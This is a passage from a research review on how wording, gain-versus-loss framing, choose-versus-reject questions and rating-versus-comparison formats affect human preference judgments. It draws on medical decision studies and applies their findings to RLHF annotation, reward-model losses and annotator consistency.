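Macchi and Zulato suspected a simpler cause, that readers could easily add up the death figures by mistake. These figures are cumulative, so the 32 deaths by one year include the 10 during treatment. Adding them up would give 10 + 32 + 66 = 108 deaths among 100 surgery patients. Readers are less likely to make this mistake with the survival figures, since the 68 people alive after a year must be among the 90 who survived the operation.

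In the first experiment, 150 students answered the original problem again, and 81.3% chose surgery after reading the survival figures, compared with 20.0% after reading the death figures. Another 180 students then read either the original wording or a clearer version, with phrases such as "22 more will have died by one year". With the original wording, 64.4% chose surgery after reading the survival figures and 22.2% after reading the death figures. With the clearer wording, 73.3% chose it after the survival figures and 71.1% after the death figures.

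A third experiment, with 430 people, used only descriptions of deaths. When the figures were cumulative, 17.0% chose surgery and about half said the numbers were wrong. When the figures gave the additional deaths in each period, 68.5% chose surgery and only 11.4% said the numbers were wrong. Misreading is therefore a convincing explanation for much of the effect in these experiments. Loss wording may still have some effect as well, because the clearer versions had only about 45 students each. The margin of error on the difference between them is roughly 19 percentage points, wide enough to include the 17-point shift cited from the original research.

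### Pregnancy rates in a choice experiment

Quaife and Chiandet (2025), in *You've Been Framed*, tested wording that is much harder to misread. In the summer of 2020 they recruited 752 women, mainly through Facebook and university research groups. All were aged 18 to 45 and using contraception. The sample was not representative, and three-quarters of the women had a university degree. Each woman made eight choices between two unnamed contraceptives and could not reject both. The contraceptives differed in effectiveness, whether they were hormonal, and whether women took them daily, monthly or every three months.

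One group read statements such as "95% of women will not become pregnant in 1 year". The other read the matching failure rate, "5% of women will become pregnant in 1 year". The survey software could not randomize, so the researchers showed the positive wording to the 411 women whose ages were even numbers and the negative wording to the 341 whose ages were odd. The groups were similar in education, contraceptive use and attitudes to risk. Quaife and Chiandet point out that people born in the same year might share preferences, but that seems unlikely to produce a consistent difference between odd and even ages.

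The negative wording made effectiveness matter more. Each percentage point of effectiveness added 0.72 to a contraceptive's value in the negative version and 0.59 in the positive one. Quaife and Chiandet call this an 18% difference because they divide the gap by the larger number, but relative to the positive version the increase is 22%. The abstract gives a p-value of 0.04, but the difference of 0.13 has a standard error of 0.04, which implies a smaller p-value.

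The difference in weights can decide a close choice. Suppose a hormonal method is 99% effective, a non-hormonal one is 95% effective, and women take both equally often. Avoiding hormones was worth 2.33 on the same scale. For a woman with average weights, the logit formula predicts a 51% chance of choosing the hormonal method under the positive wording and 63% under the negative wording. A reward model trained on similar choices would learn almost no difference in reward between the two methods under the positive wording, and a difference of about half a point under the negative wording.

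The researchers' model allowed the wording to change only the weight women gave to effectiveness. If the negative wording made women choose more consistently on every attribute, some of that change could appear in the estimate as extra weight on effectiveness.

Quaife and Chiandet also varied the time period within each woman's set of choices. A contraceptive that is 95% effective over one year is about 86% effective over three, if the risk stays the same. Women gave a percentage point of effectiveness 10% less weight when the figures covered three years. They note that this is close to what the standard British discount rate for health benefits would imply, although women may also have felt that a three-year risk was less relevant to them.

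After choosing, 68% of the women ranked effectiveness as the most important attribute. These rankings did not differ significantly between the two groups, so the wording changed the women's choices without detectably changing what they said mattered to them.

A reference point can come from past experience as well as from wording. Neuman (2014), in *Reference-dependent preferences for maternity wards*, analyzed 1,752 choices by 219 Israeli women who had recently given birth. Each choice was between a fixed ward, with two beds in a room and a 30-minute journey, and an alternative. A third bed lowered a ward's value by 0.71, while a private room raised it by only 0.21. The third bed bothered women about twice as much if their own room had had one or two beds. Loss aversion did not clearly extend to travel time, since an extra 15 minutes did not count significantly more than a saving of 15 minutes.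 Annotators may also bring their own reference points. For example, someone who has spent a month judging answers from a strong model could see an average answer as a loss.

### Where the effect is small or absent

Wording seems to influence what people do about their health less than what they choose in surveys. Cochrane's *Framing of the health information message in either negative or positive words*, a systematic review of 35 studies with 16,342 participants, covers attribute framing and goal framing, in which a message describes either the benefits of doing something or the disadvantages of not doing it. The reviewers concluded that both may have little if any consistent effect on behavior.

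A review that searched for studies up to October 2007 found that the average effect of goal framing on behavior, across 16 studies, was 0.06 standard deviations, with a confidence interval that included zero. In 11 studies of attribute framing, the average effect on how persuasive people found a message was 0.07, but the interval ran from −0.23 to 0.37, so a moderate effect remains possible.

Later findings are mixed. *Effects of Message Framing on Human Papillomavirus Vaccination* reviews 19 studies and reports no clear effect of gain or loss wording on attitudes or intentions. *The effect of promotional health message framing on the perceived benefit* reports that demand for mammograms was about 54% higher with a loss message than with a gain message, and that women were willing to pay over twice as much.

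Real treatment decisions may also be less sensitive to framing. In *Effects of outcome framing on treatment decisions in the real world*, Siminoff and Fetting examined how 100 patients and their physicians decided on further treatment for breast cancer. They expected negative descriptions to lead to more aggressive treatment, but found no significant association. A study of that size could miss a modest effect, and patients in real consultations can ask questions and hear the same risk described in several ways.

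These null results are only partly reassuring about preference data. Most of the review's evidence on behavior comes from messages that urge people to do something, such as attend a screening, and many things besides the message affect whether they do it. An annotator only has to click on a preference, so the task is more like the surveys on lung cancer and contraception, where the wording could affect the recorded choice directly.

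### Choosing one drug or rejecting the other

In *Framing the Default*, Chandrashekar and Fillon (2024) ran a preregistered experiment with 1,072 U.S. adults. Participants imagined that they needed a medication. One drug cost $20 a month but had to be taken six times a week, while the other cost $50 a month but only had to be taken once a week. Some participants answered "Which medication would you CHOOSE?" and others "Which medication would you REJECT?"

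When asked to choose a drug, 74.9% of participants took the cheaper one, but when asked to reject a drug, only 58.4% kept the cheaper one. These figures are averages over three versions of the scenario. In two of them, participants imagined that they were already taking one of the drugs, but imagining this made no significant difference. An earlier question about two jobs, one with more vacation and the other with higher pay, produced a similar gap: 69.1% preferred the job with more vacation when choosing and 54.4% when rejecting.

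In the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between the two drugs' scores shrinks from 1.09 to 0.34. The cheaper drug is preferred either way, but a model trained on the rejections would learn a weak preference for it instead of a fairly clear one.

Chandrashekar and Fillon discuss two explanations. The compatibility hypothesis is that people look for merits when they choose and for flaws when they reject. An option with great strengths and serious weaknesses could then be both chosen and rejected more often than a bland one. The accentuation hypothesis is that choosing feels like more of a commitment, so people give more weight to the differences between the options. They would then tend to favor the better option in both tasks, but by a wider margin when choosing.

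The difference matters when people compare, for example, a model answer that has a brilliant explanation and a factual slip with one that is correct but dull. Asking for the worse answer could reverse the result if compatibility is right, but would mostly reduce the margin if accentuation is right. Chandrashekar and Fillon found results that fit accentuation better, but they could not rule out compatibility because they did not vary how attractive the options were.

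They also acknowledge that questions about rejecting are unusual and may be harder to understand. If a third of participants had read "reject" as "choose", that would explain the whole difference in the medication results. It seems unlikely that so many made this mistake, but a smaller number could explain some of the effect.

### Gains and losses in annotation tasks

Most annotation questions have positive wording. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* chose the answer they would prefer to receive, on a scale that used "better" in both directions. Positive labels can still come with instructions to look for flaws. The HelpSteer3 scale from Wang, Zeng and colleagues also uses "better" in both directions, but its guidelines define "much better" partly by the other answer's faults, such as a major mistake or a failure to follow instructions.

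Safety work uses negative wording more often. In its early RLHF work, Anthropic had annotators pick the more helpful answer in ordinary conversations and the more harmful one in conversations meant to provoke bad behavior. Helpfulness and harm are different qualities, and a refusal can be harmless but useless, so a fair test of wording would compare "which is more harmful?" with "which is less harmful?" for the same pair of answers.

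Survey researchers have long known that the wording of a question can change the answers. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) cites the finding that people respond differently when asked whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements than when asked whether it should "allow" them. It adds that wording affects answers to questions about opinions more than answers to questions about facts. On that basis, wording should matter less when an annotator checks a sum than when she decides whether a joke is too cruel.

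Answers can also be worded in terms of gains or losses. Suppose a user asks about an operation, and one answer gives the survival rate as 90% while another gives the death rate as 10%. An annotator who prefers one is doing more than reacting to presentation, because she has been asked to judge the words and the user will read them too. She may reasonably prefer the answer that is kinder, clearer or more complete.

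The answer she prefers may still not be the one that helps the user more. The Cochrane review includes one study in which people understood a negatively worded message better, and weak evidence that positive wording makes a treatment seem more effective. An annotator who likes the survival rate because it makes the operation sound safer may be rewarding the less informative answer. But an annotator is right to mark down a confusing list of cumulative deaths, because many people misread it in Macchi and Zulato's experiments. Quaife and Chiandet suggest that clinicians state the yearly failure rate if they want people to understand contraceptive effectiveness and give it due weight. A developer could put similar advice in its guidelines for annotators.

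A researcher could measure each effect separately by changing only the question's wording in one test and only an answer's description of a risk in another.

A limited search found no controlled test of whether gain or loss wording changes how annotators judge model answers, so the claim that it does is inferred from research in medicine. Among the closest studies, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes an experiment in which only the question changed, but people compared paths through a task and both questions were positive. One asked which path reflected better decision-making, and the other asked which had better immediate outcomes. Ghafouri and colleagues had 15 people rate reworded prompts for harm, with inconsistent results, but the rewording did not switch between gains and losses. Other researchers have tested reward models, not annotators,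 with prompts that ask for the "best" or "worst" answer. Prospect theory has also inspired a training method called KTO, but this does not show that the theory describes the people who supplied the data.

The missing experiment would need fairly few judgments. If asking for the worse answer had as large an effect as asking people to reject a drug, about 125 independent judgments per wording would give an 80% chance of detecting it. For the same chance of detecting a smaller shift, from 69% to 64%, it would need about 1,400 per wording, still far fewer than a dataset such as HelpSteer3 contains.

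## Do comparisons, ratings and rankings reveal the same preferences?

Comparisons and ratings usually agree on which option is better when the difference is large. They often disagree in close cases, and they can give very different estimates of how much better one option is. Health economists have studied this problem for decades because their methods often give different values for the same illness.

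### Three ways to value the same illness

The simplest method is a rating scale. People mark a point between 0, for a state as bad as death, and 100, for perfect health, and the researcher divides by 100. If a person gives a state a score of $s$, would give up $g$ of her remaining $T$ years to escape it (the time trade-off), or would accept a risk of death $q$ (the standard gamble), the three values are

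$$v_{\text{rating}} = \frac{s}{100}, \qquad v_{\text{time}} = 1 - \frac{g}{T}, \qquad v_{\text{gamble}} = 1 - q.$$

Interviewers find $g$ and $q$ by changing the offer until the person has no preference between accepting and refusing it.

Lu, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Dermatology patient-derived health utility of facial angiofibroma associated with tuberous sclerosis complex*, used all three methods with 100 patients at skin clinics in Sydney. None of the patients had facial angiofibromas, which are small, red, benign growths caused by a genetic disorder. They looked at pictures and imagined living with each condition for 57 more years. On average, they gave the moderate form a score of 68, and to be rid of it they would give up 6.8 years or accept a 9% risk of immediate death.

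| Imagined condition | Rating scale | Time trade-off | Standard gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost-clear angiofibroma | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Blindness in one eye | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Moderate angiofibroma | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Blindness in both eyes | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.82 |

All three methods rank almost-clear skin first and total blindness last, but the distances between conditions differ. A year free of moderate angiofibroma is worth an extra 0.32 years of perfect health on the rating scale and 0.09 in the standard gamble. The same cream would therefore look about three and a half times as cost-effective to an insurer using the ratings as to one using the gamble. Participants always did the rating first and the gamble last, so the order may have contributed to the difference.

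The pattern is common, though. Morimoto and Fukui (2007), in *Utilities Measured by Rating Scale, Time Trade-off, and Standard Gamble*, reviewed 164 articles and found a strong tendency for rating scales to give health states the lowest values and standard gambles the highest. Weakness on one side of the body after a stroke was valued at 0.71 by rating scale, 0.88 by time trade-off and 0.91 by standard gamble. These values are almost the same as those for moderate angiofibroma.

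Wang, Hsieh and colleagues (2015) report one exception in *Comparative Assessment of Different Health Utility Measures in Systemic Lupus Erythematosus*. Chinese patients with lupus averaged 0.74 on the rating scale and 0.67 in the standard gamble. They suggest that some patients would risk death to be free of a disease that brings discrimination. The gap may also arise because the scale's zero was the worst imaginable health, while the gamble's was death. *Health Utilities of Bilateral Severe-to-Profound Hearing Loss with Assistive Devices* handled this difference by having people place "dead" on the scale too. If "dead" scores $D$ and the health state scores $X$, the adjusted value is $(X-D)/(100-D)$. If the lupus patients had placed "dead" at about 22, this adjustment would have lowered their average rating to 0.67, the same as in the gamble.

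### Why the values differ

*Individual differences in the use of the response scale* explains that answers to the standard gamble depend partly on a person's attitude to risk, and answers to the time trade-off depend partly on how much she values later years compared with sooner ones. Suppose she counts each year 5% less than the one before and values a state at 0.84. She will accept eight healthy years in place of ten impaired ones, so the formula gives 0.80. Other people refuse to give up any time to avoid a mild condition, so it gets a value of 1.

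Loss aversion raises the values people give to health states. In *QALYs without bias?* (2019), Lipman, Brouwer and Attema asked students to value slight problems with walking and everyday activities, and got 0.75 from the standard gamble and 0.67 from the time trade-off. The median student counted losses twice as much as gains. Someone who would value a state at 0.6 if she treated gains and losses alike would gain 0.4 from a cure and lose 0.6 from death. If she counts losses double, she has no preference between the state and the gamble when the risk of death is 25%, because 0.75 × 0.4 equals 2 × 0.25 × 0.6, so her standard gamble value is 0.75. Loss aversion also raises time trade-off values, because giving up years of life is a loss, but people's distorted sense of probabilities affects only the gamble. When Lipman and colleagues adjusted for all of these influences, the difference between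 the methods was no longer significant.

Many economists distrust ratings because they involve no risk or sacrifice. Åström, Lwin and colleagues (2023) reviewed 308 articles in *Use of the visual analogue scale for health state valuation*. They list the usual objections, including that people use the scale in biased ways and that a step from 40 to 50 may not mean as much as a step from 80 to 90. Researchers also disagree on the endpoints. The scale ran from the worst to the best imaginable health in 38% of the articles, and from death to perfect health in 16%. But ratings are quick and cheap to collect, and nearly everyone can complete them.

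Annotators can use the same rating scale differently. One may save the top score for an answer that could not be improved, while another gives it to any answer without errors. Asking annotators to choose between two answers avoids this problem, since they only have to pick the better one, but seeing the answers side by side can change what they pay attention to.

### Judging options alone or side by side

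Zikmund-Fisher, Fagerlin and Ubel (2004), in *Is 28% Good or Bad?*, ran surveys in which members of the public read about either one health care provider or two. One fertility clinic had a 33% success rate and was 15 minutes away, and another had a 40% success rate and was 45 minutes away. Among people who read about only one clinic, the nearer clinic received higher ratings (7.1 vs. 6.2). People who read about both rated the more successful clinic higher (6.7 vs. 5.9).

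Each of these differences is borderline significant (p = 0.046 and 0.051). But they run in opposite directions, and the 1.7-point gap between them is nearly three standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

Hsee (1996), in *The evaluability hypothesis*, proposed that a feature that is hard to judge by itself gains weight when people see the options side by side, and tested this in four experiments with college students. For example, few people know whether 33% is a good success rate for a fertility clinic, but they can easily see that it is worse than 40%. The length of a 45-minute journey, by contrast, is easy to judge without a comparison. A later review by Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues applies the same idea to reversals between joint and separate evaluation more generally.

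Both groups in the clinic survey gave ratings, so the response format cannot explain the reversal. A developer who switches from collecting ratings of single answers to collecting choices between pairs changes both the form of the response and whether the annotator sees an alternative. Collecting ratings for two answers on one screen lets the annotator see an alternative without changing the form of the response.

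It isn't obvious whether judging answers one at a time or side by side is better for training. A chatbot user normally sees one answer, so a small difference in layout that stands out only in a comparison may matter little to her. But an annotator may notice that an answer about a drug lacks a warning only when she sees one in another answer, and that omission could matter a great deal to the user.

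The response scale can also affect which features people weigh most heavily. In *Preference Reversals in Monetary and Life Expectancy Evaluations*, Chapman and Johnson (1995) had people value health items, such as perfect eyesight, and commodities, such as a day's vacation in Bermuda. People valued the health items more highly when they answered in years of life, and the commodities more highly when they answered in money. The explanation is that people give more weight to whatever resembles the scale they are using. Similarly, a scale labeled "correctness" might draw attention to facts and one labeled "quality" to style, although this experiment did not involve text.

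### Ratings and choices of model answers

The best-known comparison of formats for judging model answers is an early one, *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023). It used 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model. Thirteen workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk rated the answers one at a time from 1 to 7. Another thirteen saw the pairs and chose the better answer or called them equal. The researchers combined three people's judgments in each format, then turned the ratings into a preference for whichever answer scored higher.

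They report that the formats disagreed about 60% of the time. Most of that disagreement involves ties:

| Result for a pair | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same result in both formats | 40.6% |
| A winner in one format, a tie in the other | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

Outright reversals are therefore much rarer than one might think from the headline figure. Still, when both formats produced a winner, the winner was the same only about two-thirds of the time, compared with the half expected by chance.

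Different people used the two formats, so some of the disagreement may have nothing to do with format. Bansal and colleagues also compared one worker's choices with the combined choices of three others in the same format, giving half credit when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Scoring the two formats against each other in the same way gives 63%. Combined judgments should be steadier than one person's, so format could still have an effect, but these figures don't demonstrate one.

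In a smaller check, the same team kept the seven-point scale but had annotators rate both answers in a pair together. The resulting order disagreed with the order from separate ratings in 58% of 500 comparisons. Evaluability would predict this, but a second set of separate ratings might have disagreed with the first nearly as often.

Annotators' explanations hint at the cause. In one example, people choosing between two answers liked the denser one and found the other dull, while people rating single answers marked the dense one down for ignoring the instructions. The paper's abstract describes the opposite pattern, in which density helps in ratings and accuracy helps in comparisons, so these explanations do not support a general rule about density.

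Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had the same people rate single answers and choose between pairs, which removed the biggest weakness in comparing the two formats. Their 33 annotators, recruited through a graduate computer science course, judged 720 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset. Each person used the two formats at different times, with the items reshuffled. Annotators gave the same result in both formats 60% of the time and opposite winners 12% of the time.

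The rate of reversals is close to the earlier study's 14%, while exact agreement is much higher. But two different annotators who both made comparisons also gave the same result only 59% of the time, and they picked opposite winners in 19% of pairs. One person using two formats was therefore at least as consistent as two people using the same format. To measure the effect of the format itself, the researchers would have needed to have some annotators judge the same responses twice in the same format.

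The format affected which items annotators disagreed about most. Dsouza and Kovatchev found little overlap between the items that caused the most disagreement when annotators rated answers and those that caused the most when they chose between them. If annotators disagreed only because some answers were hard to judge, the same items should have caused disagreement in both formats.

### Reward models trained on each format

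Bansal and colleagues also trained reward models on ratings and on choices. They used judgments from GPT-3.5-Turbo because they had too few human judgments. For each of 553 new instructions, Alpaca wrote 64 answers and a reward model picked the best. Human judges then compared the picks with answers from an older OpenAI model, DaVinci-003.

When people judged answers by pairwise choice, using a reward model trained on choices to select Alpaca's answers raised its win rate by 11.2 percentage points, compared with 5.3 for a reward model trained on ratings. When judges rated answers one at a time, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points respectively, so the large advantage of training on choices disappeared. A developer who collects comparisons and then tests the model with more comparisons could easily overestimate the improvement.

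NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference dataset allows a closer comparison because it has human ratings and choices for the same pairs of answers. The ratings and choices have a correlation of 0.90, much higher than the 0.55 that Dsouza and Kovatchev found, but NVIDIA's annotators chose right after rating both answers, so the two measurements were not independent. The researchers also removed outliers and averaged the remaining judgments, which raises the correlation.

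Annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues take this as evidence that choices reveal finer differences than a five-point scale can. This is plausible because two answers can both deserve a 3 even if one is slightly better. But the way they processed the votes could produce many of these preferences by chance.

Suppose annotators see no difference and, with no tie option, choose "slightly better" for one side at random. With three annotators, all three agree in a quarter of tasks, and the average rounds to zero in the rest. With four or five annotators, only the three most similar votes count. At least three of four annotators agree in five tasks out of eight, and at least three of five always agree, so every task with five annotators appears to have a winner. The dataset had three to five annotators per task,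 so 45.5% is within the range that guessing would produce.

The NVIDIA team then trained reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The regression model learned to predict helpfulness ratings by minimizing the squared error. The others used the Bradley-Terry formula, with or without the strength of each preference, $m$, which is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". If $\Delta$ is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected one's, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, the three losses are

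$$-\log \sigma(\Delta), \qquad -\log \sigma(\Delta - m), \qquad -m\log \sigma(\Delta).$$

The first version is the standard loss. The second, the margin version, requires a wider gap between the two responses' scores when the preference is stronger. The third, the scaled version, counts a "much better" judgment three times.

| Reward model | Score on RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
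| Standard Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry with margin | 91.5 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry, starting from the regression model | 93.7 |

RewardBench tests whether a reward model gives the higher score to the better of two answers, in 2,985 pairs with an accepted winner. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as training uses all the information in it, including strength of preference. The 0.3-point gap between the regression and scaled models supports their conclusion, since it is within the margin of error of about one point. Combining the formats gains 0.7 points over regression alone, which is also within that margin and so is weak evidence that the formats carry different information.

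Unlike in the study by Bansal and colleagues, ratings did well here even though the test consists of comparisons. However, many of RewardBench's pairs contain a good answer and a clearly bad one. The formats differ most on close pairs, so a benchmark like this can miss the difference. The NVIDIA team also found in early experiments that Bradley-Terry models did comparatively poorly when trained on preferences inferred from ratings, which suggests that the two kinds of data aren't interchangeable.

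### Ties and strength of preference

NVIDIA left out a tie option to keep annotators from avoiding a choice and to make them look harder for differences. Ties are common when people can choose them. Workers called 31% of pairs equal in the comparisons by Bansal and colleagues, and annotators had no clear preference 20% of the time in those by Dsouza and Kovatchev.

Forcing a choice does little harm if undecided people pick at random, but it can increase framing effects. Suppose 50 of 100 annotators prefer the rhymed goldfish poem, 20 prefer the looser one and 30 don't care. If the 30 split evenly, the rhymed poem wins 65 votes and leads by 0.62 in Bradley-Terry score. If two-thirds of the 30 choose whichever poem is on the left, the rhymed poem leads by 0.85 when shown on the left and by 0.41 when shown on the right.

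A tie button would keep those 30 votes out of the count, but the result depends on how the developer treats the ties. Many developers discard them because the basic formula doesn't allow for ties. The rhymed poem would then win 50 of 70 votes and lead by 0.92, which overstates how much people like it. Counting each tie as half a vote for each poem brings the lead back to 0.62, with no effect of position. However, a tie button also lets annotators in a hurry click "tie" without reading either answer.

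Strength scales record more than simple choices do, but they bring back the problems of ratings, because one person's "much better" may be another's "slightly better". They can also change the winner. If 69 annotators find a rhymed poem slightly better and 31 find a looser one much better, the standard loss puts the rhymed poem ahead by 0.80. If a developer trained on these individual votes with the scaled loss, the 31 votes would count three times each, for a total weight of 93 against 69, and the looser poem would lead by 0.30. Whether it should win depends on whose preferences should count and how much, which the developer decides, perhaps without noticing, by choosing a loss function.

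*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) points out that asking annotators how strong their preferences are takes extra effort, and that they may not judge this well. Its method instead infers strength from signals such as how quickly an annotator chooses, since faster choices often reflect stronger preferences. Some people are faster than others, so the method compares decision times only within similar groups, such as one annotator's choices. In tests on simulated choices, it needed 61% to 83% of the data to match a standard Bradley-Terry model. Real decision times may be harder to use, because a long model response takes longer to read however good it is.

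### Rankings and best-worst scaling

Showing annotators more than two answers at a time also provides more information. InstructGPT's annotators ranked several at once. A ranking of four answers contains six pairwise comparisons, but these are not independent judgments, because misreading one answer affects all three comparisons that include it.

In best-worst scaling, people pick only the best and worst options. With four answers, this settles five of the six pairwise comparisons, all but the one between the middle two. Mühlbacher, Kaczynski and colleagues found 53 uses of the method in health research (*Experimental measurement of preferences in health and healthcare using best-worst scaling*, 2016). In some of these studies, people choose between whole treatments, as in a discrete choice experiment. In others, they see a single treatment and pick its best and worst features. A migraine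 patient might say that the best thing about a drug is that it prevents four attacks a month and the worst is its 20% risk of nausea.

Naming features in this way helps show whether one feature, such as waiting time, matters more overall than another, such as continuity of care. *Estimating preferences for a dermatology consultation using Best-Worst Scaling* explains that discrete choice experiments cannot show this directly. They measure how much a change in a feature is worth, relative to some starting point. But like treatment decisions, discrete choices make patients accept or refuse a treatment as a whole. In *A Think Aloud Study Comparing the Validity and Acceptability of Discrete Choice*, Whitty, Walker and colleagues (2014) had 24 adults talk through their decisions and heard clear evidence of people trading one feature against another in the discrete choice task.

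Mühlbacher and colleagues say that best-worst scaling avoids the known weaknesses of rating and ranking scales. It does avoid differences in how people use numbers, but not order effects, since respondents in the public involvement survey described earlier slightly favored the top item in a list. It also combines a question about merits with one about flaws, and the experiment on choosing and rejecting drugs suggests that people may not answer these as exact opposites. A developer could check this for model answers by fitting one reward model to the "best" choices and another to the "worst".

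### Are comparisons more reliable?

Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence that annotators agree more when they compare answers than when they rate them, although developers often prefer comparisons because they expect this. Agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for comparisons, where 1 is perfect agreement. When the researchers looked only at which answer won, the scores were 0.38 for preferences inferred from ratings and 0.40 for direct choices. The annotators were students with deliberately general instructions, so professionals with detailed guidelines might produce a different result.

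High agreement can also come from how researchers process the data. In HelpSteer2-Preference, agreement on the raw preferences was 0.49. It rose to 0.84 after the team dropped outlying votes and tasks where the remaining votes were still far apart, and to 0.88 after it removed ties. The remaining labels may well be better for training, but agreement calculated after discarding disagreement isn't evidence that people found the task easy.

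Agreement between annotators doesn't show that they weighed the right things. If each annotator has a 69% chance of choosing the rhymed poem, two of them will agree 57% of the time. If always placing that poem on the left raises the chance to 75%, they will agree 62.5% of the time. The framing effect makes the data look more reliable. A format that led everyone to overvalue length or confident wording would do the same.

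In a better test, researchers would control how the answers in each pair differ. They could add a factual error to one copy of an answer and padding to another, then measure how much each change affects ratings and comparisons. The more useful format would be the one in which annotators penalize the error more heavily and don't reward the padding, even if they agree with each other less.

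## How stable are annotators' judgments when the content stays the same?

Annotators' judgments of model answers seem to be only moderately stable. In the most direct test, people who saw the same two answers again three days later preferred the same one about two-thirds of the time. It is much less clear how much of this instability comes from presentation, because researchers have rarely had annotators judge some items twice unchanged and others twice with the wording changed.

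### Why a test needs both kinds of repeat

A simple way to write the score that a person gives an answer is

$$s = q + f + e,$$

where $q$ is her view of the content, $f$ is the effect of the presentation and $e$ is random error. If she scores the answer again in the same presentation, $q$ and $f$ cancel, so any difference between her two scores is error. If the presentation changes, the difference also includes the change in $f$. Unchanged repeats therefore measure how much scores move anyway, and reworded repeats test whether they move further or in a consistent direction.

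The direction in which choices shift is usually better evidence of a framing effect than how often they change. In the goldfish example, the rhymed poem wins 75% of choices when it is on the left and 62% when it is on the right. If each choice is an independent draw at those rates, a person picks the same poem twice 58% of the time when the layout stays the same and 56% of the time when the poems switch sides. A researcher who only counted how often people contradicted themselves would probably miss this 13-point framing effect, and might mistake ordinary error for a framing effect.

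### Repeat tests in health research

Health researchers often put the same choice into a survey twice. In the discrete choice experiment *Understanding depression treatment and perinatal service preferences of Kenyan pregnant adolescents*, 57.9% of choices were the same both times. Respondents could choose either treatment or reject both, and about 45% of choices would have matched by chance if the two treatments were equally popular.

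*Experience and rationality under risk*, a study of choices between risky options, found that people made the same choice again 70.8% of the time when they had been nearly indifferent between the options. It describes reversal rates of up to a third as common. The reversals had no clear direction, which is consistent with random error.

Answers can also look stable because nearly everyone gives the same one. In *Using willingness-to-pay to establish patient preferences for cancer testing in primary care*, 47 of 48 people gave the same answer when asked again whether they wanted a cancer test, but the great majority of people in the study wanted testing at every level of risk. When asked again how much they would pay, 58% chose the same price band and 33% gave the same amount.

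Individual answers can change even when the average barely does. In *Examining the Feasibility and Acceptability of Valuing the Arabic Version of SF-6D*, 21 people in Lebanon valued health states by standard gamble twice, three to four weeks apart. The average value changed by less than 0.01, although six people reversed the order of the worst states. The valuation method also affects stability. *Obstetrical outcome valuations by patients, professionals, and laypersons* reports better test-retest reliability for a rating scale than for the time trade-off.

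### Repeating judgments of model answers

In the three-day test from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, mentioned earlier, people favored the same answer in 68% of 75 repeated comparisons. Only ten people took part, and they judged answers to their own past ChatGPT queries without seeing their earlier choices. Switching to "about the same" counted as a change. Participants in the main study chose that option 18% of the time, so random clicking would produce a match rate nearer 41% than 50%.

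"Much better" choices stayed the same more often than "slightly better" ones (73.9% against 58.6%), so the researchers set aside the slight preferences and built their reward model on the 291 clear ones, out of 673 judgments that expressed a preference. Slight preferences probably are less stable, but this test is weak evidence for it. The 15-point gap has a margin of error of about 22 points, and with only ten participants, one or two careless ones could have had a large effect.

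Some judgments of model answers are steadier. Annotators in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale, then re-rated some pairs after a long delay with the answers in reverse order. Every repeat rating was within one point of the first. Random ratings would be that close about half the time. However, similarity is a more descriptive question than preference, and two answers are equally alike in either order. Although annotators were consistent with themselves, they agreed only weakly with each other about overall similarity, with a chance-corrected score of 0.37.

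### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri and colleagues proposed using consistency to identify real preferences, and they sort annotators' responses into four types. They applied these types to 44 cases from the PRISM dataset in which one person gave the same answer very different scores.

| Type | What happened | Suggested handling | PRISM cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator had no view but had to respond | Exclude or give less weight | 25 |
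| Constructed preference | She formed a view from whatever stood out at the time | Improve the question, interpret with caution | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | She misread the answer or misunderstood the task | Fix the task or screen annotators | 4 |
| Genuine preference | She had a real view, though perhaps an unsettled one | Use for training | 1 |

Their consistency checks are meant to catch different problems. Repeating an item later should expose non-attitudes, rewording it should expose constructed preferences, and reversing the order should catch annotators who take shortcuts. A developer can also compare an annotator's responses to different items that involve the same value.

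The cheapest way to check an annotator's consistency is to repeat 5% to 8% of their items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. In one example, repeating 5% of items adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. The recommended minimum is 15 to 20 repeats per annotator. With 20 repeats, the margin of error for someone who is consistent 70% of the time is about 20 percentage points, so the check can identify annotators who click at random but is too imprecise to rank the others by consistency.

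### Repeated ratings in PRISM

PRISM participants rated answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". According to *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), the software recorded a score from 1 to 100 that participants never saw. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 683 pairs of similar items, each pair scored by the same person, and found that the scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of them (19.9%).

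They chose 15 points as the threshold for more than ordinary noise because it is roughly one standard deviation of the changes in a person's scores. But if those changes follow a bell curve, about a third will be larger than one standard deviation. Many of the 136 pairs were also not true repeats, since only 65 had identical answers and only 44 of those came from the same model.

The researchers classified these 44 cases, whose scores differed by 35 points on average. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100, which the researchers called a non-attitude. Another gave scores of 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers called this a constructed preference, because the reply could seem either balanced or evasive. An answer that only repeated the user's question got 47 and then 1, which suggests that the annotator didn't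 read it properly the first time.

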